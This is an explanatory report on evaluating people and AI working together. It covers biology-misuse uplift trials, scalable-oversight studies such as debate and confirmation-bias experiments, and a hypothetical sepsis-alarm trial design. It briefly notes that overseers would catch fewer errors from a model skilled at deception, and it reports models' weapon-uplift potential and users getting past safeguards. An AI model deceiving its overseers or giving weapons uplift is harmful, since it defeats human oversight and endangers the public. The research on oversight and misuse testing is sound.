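The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25% and the models alone scored 49%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the models too little, since those who deferred to them more tended to score higher. A hospital team that does worse than its AI is wasting some of the AI's ability. In a misuse test, the same gap means the measured uplift is probably too low, because users who had learned to follow the model would have done better.

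People did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone. However, a few participants found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that benchmark early.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153, randomly assigned | 10 who alternated, 47 randomly assigned |
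| Time | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | over 17% |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | about 5% |
| Effect of AI (95% interval) | Ratio of rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Better models do not explain why AI seemed to help less in the laboratory than in the computer study, since both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safety filters do not explain it either. They were off in the laboratory, and in the computer study 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

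Participants' skill in using the models may partly explain the results. Some people in the computer study had experience testing language models. The laboratory participants had four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more photographs, were no more successful at growing cells.

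The most obvious difference is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

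Some kinds of tacit knowledge are harder to acquire than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks without supervision, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. The laboratory trial gives this some support. Its designers expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI succeeded.

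Bad advice from the models also contributed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the central tasks. Before any hands-on work, participants had to make two choices that they could settle entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a correct combination and method in their last attempt.

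Twelve people completed the task. The success rate at the hands-on stage is 21% if all 56 original participants are counted, which makes manual skill look like the main obstacle. It rises to 41% if only the 29 who could have succeeded are counted. The other 27 might have failed at this stage anyway, but better advice would have given more of them a chance.

The form of the tasks also matters. Each correct answer counted separately in the computer study, but in the laboratory one wrong choice could ruin days of work, and a participant had to complete three tasks to count as a success. A model that usually gives good advice can therefore raise test scores a great deal while most people still fail to finish the laboratory tasks. Participants with AI got further through the steps, so more of them might have finished in a longer trial.

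### Why a null result expires

The laboratory trial is reassuring about beginners who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks, but much less so about later models. METR points out that four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, whereas a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

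Newer models could remove some of the obstacles that limited the AI group. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the conversations, and handle badly written requests better. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. Better advice would not improve participants' manual skill, but the notebooks suggest that manual skill was only part of the problem.

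Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and coordinate the equipment. But people built the laboratory, supplied the materials and dealt with some failures. Its developers did not measure how much a novice could do with it.

In later human trials, participants have mostly written plans. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on writing a virology protocol and one on planning a catastrophic scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that report, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The summary also gives 5.6 failures for the still older Claude Opus 4.5, so uplift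 may not rise with every release. Developers would need to test each model or accept some uncertainty between trials.

Developers' judgements have become less reassuring. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could give well-resourced groups significant uplift if it had no safeguards, but that it fell short of the company's threshold for new kinds of weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known kind of weapon. These judgements draw on other kinds of evidence, so repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be a valuable check on them.

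The people in a trial can become as unrepresentative as the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial of novices would miss the people AI helps most. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when they attempt something new.

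METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to every model. Between trials, a model could be more dangerous than anyone has measured for months. METR considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards later. A developer cannot tighten them once it has published a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

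It would help to decide in advance how much uplift should change a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. This is an opinion about a rare event, but a developer can use it to plan before the result arrives.

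### Checking work that is too hard to check

People who oversee an AI may need help from that AI, or another one, to find mistakes in work they cannot follow, such as a legal analysis. *Scalable oversight* is research into methods that let a weaker judge check a stronger AI. One method is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

Any such method has to work better than simply accepting the AI's answers, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a judge who catches 40% of its errors but wrongly rejects 3% of its good answers is right about 94% of the time. The judge is therefore slightly less accurate than someone who accepts every answer, like the clinician who copied the AI on every scan, even though only the judge provides any oversight.

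#### Talking to the AI

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. It is broader than automation bias because the belief can come from any source.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that GPT-3.5, asked directly, would get exactly three of each person's four right. Participants gave an answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

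| | Correct answers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the AI | 55% (51 to 58) |
| People afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% (65 to 73) |
| People afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% (69 to 77) |
| AI alone | 75% |

Talking to the AI made people more accurate, but they would have scored higher if they had copied its first answer every time. The two groups combined scored 71%, significantly less than the AI alone.

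The AI misled people more often than their average accuracy suggests. Each of the 192 people faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and only 72 of them (37.5%) got it right, which is worse than a coin toss. On the other questions, people were right about 82% of the time.

People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, and showed no sign of making more mistakes when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, partly because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Readers' confidence was also less accurate overall, because people who had not read the arguments trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right.

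#### Research that confirms the wrong answer

The second study gave people more time and a way to check the facts. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their confidence in each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final judgement. Half of them received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

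The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The research had some value, since they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. If an AI describes a legal rule correctly and then misapplies it, someone who looks up the rule will find that the description was right and may trust the conclusion more. The participants seem to have done something like this.

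The last 39 participants became more confident in wrong answers even though they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer on most of the questions.

Ten other people answered the questions with web search alone and were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. Their scores varied much more. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than almost everyone. This group was small and was not randomly assigned, but the pattern is consistent with GPT-4's answers pulling both strong and weak participants towards its own score of 75%. An organisation with a few very good checkers might get more from them by hiding the AI's answer until they have finished.

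Someone whose job is to decide whether a model is safe probably expects a capable model to pass, and knows which verdict the employer would prefer. Recchia and colleagues warn that such expectations could bias the person's judgement before any oversight method is used.

#### When AI help made judges more accurate

Results were more encouraging in the debate studies that Recchia and colleagues review, where judges who heard both sides did better than judges who heard a single AI adviser. But that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. An adviser that chooses its own side and is usually right is much harder to outperform. As of 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method had outperformed such an adviser with human judges and a modern leading model.

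A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the participants' success may have come from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This works well as long as people know things the model does not, which becomes less common as models improve.

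Newer evidence from the computer study of biology novices suggests that AI makes people both more accurate and more confident. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI were more confident throughout, and that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. When they said they were certain, they scored about 45%, compared with 35% for people without AI, so someone who relied on that certainty would still be wrong more than half the time.

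In the first confirmation-bias study, people overcame a wrong first answer in 72 cases. In 20 of these, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. They would find fewer contradictions if the model made the same mistake consistently or was good at deception.

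## How to test a person and an AI together for safety

Most trials of people working with AI leave part of the safety question open. The Kenyan trial did not measure how AI Consult performed alone, the Polish colonoscopy study did not assign AI at random, and many of the pooled experiments measured only overall accuracy. A hospital can avoid these gaps by designing its test around the harm it wants to prevent.

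Suppose a hospital is considering an AI alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easier to treat if caught early. The alarm monitors each patient's vital signs and blood results. When these suggest sepsis, it messages the ward doctor with the likely source of the infection and a recommended antibiotic. The doctor then decides whether to treat. The alarm and all its results are imaginary.

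### Name the harm before the trial

The hospital should first write down which harm it hopes to reduce and how it will count that harm, so that nobody can choose the measure after seeing the results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists what a question about cause and effect has to specify, using a delirium alert as the example, and the same list works for sepsis.

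| | For the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The alarm and the ward's procedure for responding to it |
| Comparison | Usual care without the alarm |
| Outcome | Sepsis with no antibiotic within three hours of the first signs |
| Patients | Adults on general wards who do not have sepsis on admission |
| Period | Admission to discharge |
| Effect | Difference in late treatments per 1,000 patients |

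Kosmidis and colleagues point out that a trial measures the effect of the model and the workflow together, so the intervention includes the ward's procedure. The alarm might help on a ward where it reaches the doctor's phone but not on one where it appears on a screen nobody watches.

The hospital also needs to measure the harm that the alarm could cause. The obvious harm is unnecessary treatment, since antibiotics have side effects and overusing them breeds resistant bacteria.

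### Compare the doctor, the alarm and the two together

The first stage uses records of past patients, because sending a doctor a deliberately wrong message about a current patient would be unethical. Doctors see each record as it stood at the time, without knowing what happened next.

In the first arm of the trial, doctors judge patients unaided. In the second, the alarm is used alone, and every patient it flags counts as treated. In the third, doctors judge patients with the alarm. The researchers assign patients to doctors at random and never show a doctor the same patient in two arms. They need both the doctor-only and alarm-only arms to test for augmentation and synergy.

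Specialists who have not seen the alarm's output should decide which patients had sepsis. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep clinicians marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The AI alone and the clinicians with AI both did better than unaided clinicians when scored against the clinical standard used to train the AI. Such a standard favours the AI, so the researchers also built a second one from the combined judgements of several scorers.

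The trial should recruit doctors who would use the alarm at work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people choose when to follow an AI. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

The researchers must also decide when the doctor sees the alarm. Most of the experiments in the review asked people for an answer, showed them the AI's, and let them revise their own. Comparing the two answers shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. But on a ward the alarm will often arrive before the doctor has thought about sepsis, and people who have committed to an answer may be slow to change it. Half the doctors in the joint arm could answer before seeing the alarm, while the other half use it as they would at work. If both halves reach similar results, asking for a first answer probably did little to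 distort them.

The timing of the AI's help can also matter. Kraft and colleagues found that clinicians counted sleep disruptions more accurately when they used the AI afterwards as a check than when they had it from the start, though they worked faster with it from the start and most preferred working that way.

### Include alarms that are right, partly right and wrong

If the alarm is right about nearly every patient in the trial, the results will show little about what doctors do when it is wrong. The researchers should include enough of the alarm's real mistakes to measure this, add planted ones if necessary, and report those results separately.

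An average can hide whether people catch an AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at overruling wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

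Advice can also be partly right. The alarm might correctly warn of sepsis but recommend penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. A doctor who treats the sepsis with another drug has responded correctly, but that decision can't be recorded accurately in a log whose only options are "accepted" and "rejected". The researchers should score the warning, the source of infection and the drug separately.

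Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this problem is worse with language models, because a conversation may contain no single moment of decision and an early suggestion can shape everything the user asks next. They propose comparing a user's draft with the final version, tracking the AI's influence from one turn to the next, and recording whether users check what it tells them. If the alarm had a chat window, the hospital could log whether the doctor opened the blood results or examined the patient before acting.

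### Weight errors by frequency and severity

Sepsis is rare on an ordinary ward. If it develops in 2% of patients, the researchers would need 10,000 randomly chosen records to find 200 cases. They can instead choose the records of 200 patients with sepsis and 200 without, then adjust the results to match how often sepsis occurs on the ward.

They also need to decide how bad each error is. Expected harm per patient is:

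H = Σ (share of patients of this type × rate of this error among them × severity of the error)

The sum covers every type of patient and every kind of error. The shares come from the ward and the error rates from the trial. A panel of doctors and patients set the severity weights in advance. Here, a missed case of sepsis has a weight of 50 and an unnecessary treatment a weight of 1.

| | Sepsis missed | Treated unnecessarily | Accuracy in the trial | Accuracy at ward frequencies | Expected harm per 1,000 patients |
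|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 30% | 10% | 80% | 89.6% | 398 |
| Alarm alone | 15% | 25% | 80% | 75.2% | 395 |
| Doctor with alarm | 20% | 12% | 84% | 87.8% | 318 |

For the doctor alone, the calculation is 1,000 × (0.02 × 0.30 × 50 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 1) = 398. The doctor and the alarm are equally accurate in the trial, but at ward frequencies the alarm is 14 percentage points less accurate because it flags so many healthy patients. The doctor alone is the most accurate of the three on the ward, but the doctor with the alarm does the least harm when errors are weighted by their severity.

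People will disagree about the weight of 50, so the hospital should report the weights at which the best option changes. The doctor alone is best if a missed case is less than about 10 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Between 10 and 127 times, the doctor with the alarm is best. Above 127 times, treating everyone the alarm flags is best.

Developers make a similar choice when they set an alarm's threshold, though the weight may be hard to see. Kraft and colleagues chose theirs with the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real events that the system detects):

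F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In this score, a missed event counts as much as four false alarms. That weight may suit sleep recordings, but it is probably too low for sepsis.

Reweighting corrects the arithmetic but doesn't account for changes in how the doctors behave. In a trial where half the patients have sepsis, doctors will soon expect it and may look harder for it than they would at work. Some of them should therefore judge a long series of mostly routine patients, to show whether they miss a larger share of cases when sepsis is rare. Sampling error also remains: with 200 cases of sepsis judged once in each arm, the ten-point drop in misses has a margin of error of at least eight points either way.

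### Measure what doctors do with the alarm

Asking people in a questionnaire how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for recording their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

The hospital should log the doctor's first decision, the alarm's output and the final decision for each patient. Suppose it has first decisions for all 400 patients in the trial. The doctor and the alarm were both right about 254 of them and both wrong about 14. They disagreed about the other 132.

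| | With sepsis | Without sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the alarm was right | 51 | 15 | 66 |
| Of these, doctor adopted the alarm's answer | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Only the doctor was right | 21 | 45 | 66 |
| Of these, doctor kept the right answer | 11 | 35 | 46 |

The next table calculates the common measures of reliance from these figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for all of them except over-reliance.

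| Measure | Formula | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 324/400 = 81% | Whether the AI was right, or changed anything |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 56/132 = 42% | Whether the switch was a mistake |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final decisions ÷ initial disagreements | 82/132 = 62% | Whether people followed the AI too much or too little |
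| Over-reliance | Wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers | 34/80 = 42.5% | Whether people would have made the same mistake alone |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Right AI answers adopted ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 36/66 = 55% | Harm from wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 46/66 = 70% | Benefit lost by rejecting right advice |

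RAIR and RSR are the s and k of the formula for team accuracy. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits their definitions to Schemmer and colleagues (2023). They are the most useful pair in the table if researchers report them separately for dangerous cases. The doctors kept 70% of their right answers overall, but only 11 of 21 among patients with sepsis. In the other ten cases, a doctor suspected sepsis, saw that the alarm was silent and dropped the correct diagnosis.

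Combining these measures into one number can be misleading. Lee's *reliance slope* is the percentage of the AI's right answers that people accept minus the percentage of its wrong answers that they accept, and a higher slope is supposed to mean better judgement. The doctors accepted 91% of the alarm's right answers and 42.5% of its wrong ones, a slope of 48 points. But doctors who never looked at the alarm would have scored 62 points, because their own answers would have matched 79% of its right answers (254 of 320) and 17.5% of its wrong ones (14 of 80).

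*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) instead divides the rate at which people adopt right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. In the cases where these doctors and the alarm disagreed, the ratio is 55% divided by 30%, or 1.8. A doctor who adopted 9% of the right advice and 5% of the wrong advice would have the same ratio while mostly ignoring the alarm.

#### Finding out what to fix

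When a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers often conclude that people followed the AI too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that, in the same experiments, researchers often attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. The two findings seem to contradict each other because neither separates how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases.

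Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who uses all the available information to choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. Suppose expected harm is 395 with the alarm alone and 318 with the doctors' actual decisions. The ideal decision-maker could reduce it to 195, or to 235 if required to follow the alarm exactly as often as the doctors do.

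Following the alarm too often or too rarely therefore accounts for 40 points of harm, and following it for the wrong patients accounts for another 83. Training that only told these doctors to trust the alarm more, or less, could prevent at most the first 40. The hospital would gain more by helping them recognise when the alarm is likely to be wrong. This method requires a lot of data, because researchers have to estimate what the ideal decision-maker would do, but it counts serious mistakes more heavily than trivial ones.

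### Test recovery, then test again later

Lee also proposes counting near-misses, which are high-risk cases where the AI was wrong but the person still made the right decision. Lee divides them by all cases, so a low rate could mean that the AI rarely errs or that people rarely notice its errors. Dividing by the number of high-risk cases the AI got wrong would show how often people made the right decision despite its error. The alarm failed to flag 30 of the patients with sepsis. Doctors who had the alarm treated 11 of those 30, although their first answers had been right for 21.

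The test should also measure how long doctors take to recover from the alarm's errors. When the alarm sends a wrong message, researchers can measure the time from the message to the doctor's decision to overrule it. When it wrongly stays silent, they have to start timing at the first signs of sepsis. The patient's record could then continue for several simulated hours to show whether a doctor who wrongly ruled out sepsis reconsiders as the patient gets worse.

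These results describe doctors who are new to the alarm. After six months of use, the hospital should repeat the test with new records and turn the alarm off for some of them. Doctors from wards without the alarm should take the same test, since everyone's performance may change for other reasons. The hospital should also test again after a major software update, because the alarm may start to fail on patients for whom doctors have learned to trust it. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments measure reliance in single interactions and do not follow how it develops.

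Tests on recorded cases cannot show whether the alarm prevents harm, so the last stage is a trial on real wards. The hospital would randomly choose which wards receive the alarm's warnings. It would assign whole wards because doctors on the same ward share patients and would soon share the warnings too. On the comparison wards, the alarm could run without alerting staff, so researchers would know which patients it would have flagged, though not what would have happened if someone had acted.

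The ward trial would count late treatments as its main result, because a single hospital is unlikely to have enough deaths to show a difference in mortality. Even then, the result may be unclear. Kosmidis and colleagues found ten studies in nursing and midwifery that measured the effect of introducing a machine-learning tool. Some reported benefits, including lower mortality, but several of the controlled comparisons found no effect or were too imprecise to tell.

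### A taxonomy of readiness

Lee's *From Accuracy to Readiness* sorts measures like these into four families, according to the question each one answers.

| Family | Question | Examples for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened? | Late treatments, gain over the doctor or the alarm alone |
| Reliance | How did people use the AI? | Right and wrong alarms accepted, time taken to overrule |
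| Safety signals | What went wrong? | Correct diagnoses dropped, near-misses, treatments reversed after review |
| Learning | What changed over time? | Results after six months, after an update or with the alarm off |

The families make it easier to see what a trial has left out. Lee also suggests a remedy for each bad result. For instance, if doctors accept too many wrong alarms, the hospital could train them on examples of the alarm's failures or specify types of patient for whom nobody should use it.

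Some safety signals come from the hospital's own rules. Suppose doctors must call a senior colleague whenever they overrule an alarm for a patient with low blood pressure. The log would show how often they overruled one without calling, which is better evidence of supervision than a written policy.

Lee's measure of harm caused by AI counts every case in which a person's first decision was right and the final one was wrong. This may include errors the AI didn't cause, because a doctor who looks at a record twice may change a correct answer without any alarm. To find out how many changes the alarm caused, researchers would need a group of doctors who reconsider their answers without seeing it.

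Lee describes the proposed framework as a starting point. It sets no standard for how good the results have to be before a doctor and an alarm are ready for real patients, so the hospital would have to set one, preferably as a limit on expected harm.

### The case for testing teams

Such a trial costs far more than running a model on a benchmark, and developers have little reason to pay for one while leaderboards rank models working alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue in their position paper that these rankings also affect what developers build. If a model is scored on answering alone, developers aren't rewarded for training it to ask useful questions or adapt to the user's expertise. Much of their case concerns jobs and economic power, because they expect tests that pit AI against people to encourage products that replace people.

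They would keep standalone tests as the first of three tiers. These are fast and cheap, so developers can use them to screen every model for basic ability. The second tier uses surrogates, AI models that stand in for human users, to compare designs quickly. The third tier uses real participants to test systems that are close to deployment. The hospital could run each new version of the alarm on old records, try different wordings of its message on simulated doctors, and save the three-arm trial for versions it intends to use.

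Kulveit and colleagues accept that human trials are slower and more expensive, since researchers need ethical approval and have to recruit people. But they say laboratories could share platforms and hire outside firms to find participants, as drug companies do. They also cite LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, as proof that crowdsourcing can work at scale. LMArena is a weak precedent for safety tests because its users only have to say which answer they prefer, whereas the sepsis trial needs doctors' time and a specialist panel.

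Their better reply is that few models need the third tier. A developer who tests hundreds of versions a year might run only one or two human trials. But this works only if the cheaper tiers pick out the right versions, and surrogates may not. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that today's surrogates probably understate fatigue, emotion and the variety of real users, and would use them only for early screening. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did far better than real people, which supports that caution.

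Another objection is that people vary too much for the results to be reproducible. Researchers in medicine and psychology deal with this by recruiting larger samples or testing the same person under several conditions. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI an especially important source of variation and suggest learning to measure it early.

For a first benchmark, they propose having programmers fix real faults in open-source software. It would compare a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. Participants would also work without AI before and after, to show whether they had gained or lost skill.

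The measures they list include appropriate reliance and recovery from mistakes, but none counts harm directly. A team could score well on communication, satisfaction and the quality of its results and still miss more cases of sepsis. Hospitals would need to add a measure of errors weighted by severity.

### The case for removing the person

A three-arm trial may show that the AI does less harm alone than with a person. The hospital then has to ask why it should keep a person involved.

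Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion of this problem between Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School and Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment. Cachon argues that as an AI improves, employers have to pay more to get anyone to check it carefully. Moehring suggests automating decisions where the AI is confident and giving people more time for the hard ones. The pooled experiments support this, since teams did clearly worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner.

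Radpour makes the case for keeping both the doctor and the AI, citing a study in which AI support reduced doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This shows that the AI helped the doctors, but showing that the doctors improved on the AI's results would require a comparison with the AI alone.

A doctor who receives hundreds of alarms a day and has seconds for each will take the blame for errors without being able to prevent them. This weakens a common argument for keeping a person involved, which is that patients and courts want someone who can answer for a decision. A hospital could instead make a named manager responsible for the automated system, with the authority to stop it and the data to decide when.

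Rare failures are a stronger reason for caution because ruling them out takes so many cases. If an AI handles n cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To show that fewer than one decision in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. A doctor adds protection only by catching some of those failures, and the hospital can test whether doctors do so by planting errors.

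Unfamiliar conditions are harder still, because the AI could continue to report high confidence while its accuracy fell sharply. Its past performance would then be a poor guide. For example, a new blood analyser might report results in different units, or an epidemic might bring in patients unlike any in the AI's training data. Someone who knows that the analyser is new has information that the AI lacks. The hospital can include such cases in its trial by using records from other hospitals and simulating broken equipment.

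These arguments favour automating particular actions rather than whole jobs. A high-confidence alarm could trigger a blood test without anyone's approval, because an unnecessary test does little harm and a doctor can still act on the result. Letting the alarm withhold antibiotics when a doctor suspects sepsis would be much riskier. The hospital should test partial automation as a separate trial arm, because doctors who see only the difficult cases may behave differently.

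### What guidelines and the law require

Kosmidis and colleagues describe two reporting guidelines that partly address how to test a person and an AI together. CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, emphasises a tool's intended use, its users, its inputs and outputs, and how people interact with it. DECIDE-AI, for early tests in live clinical care, also covers human factors and how the tool fits into the workflow. Both specify what researchers should report, but they don't set a level of team performance that a product has to reach.

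For medical devices, the FDA recommends comparing how clinicians perform with and without software that marks images. This is only a recommendation, and it would not cover a sepsis alarm that reads vital signs.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each decision, which leaves some room for automation under supervision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

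Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a trial, or any other evidence, of how well people and the system perform together. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor might check compliance. A checklist could ask whether the system has a stop button and whether staff have been trained on automation bias. This is cheap, but a hospital could tick every box even if its doctors never overruled a wrong alarm. The auditor could instead ask for an experiment that measures whether staff notice and correct errors. That would be much better evidence, but small companies may lack the time and expertise for it, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

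Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. When they wrote in April 2025, standards bodies were still working out how to test for oversight.

The duty does not apply yet. Another online edition of the law, *Article 14*, gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act as first passed included medical devices in Annex I, so the later date would apply to the sepsis alarm.
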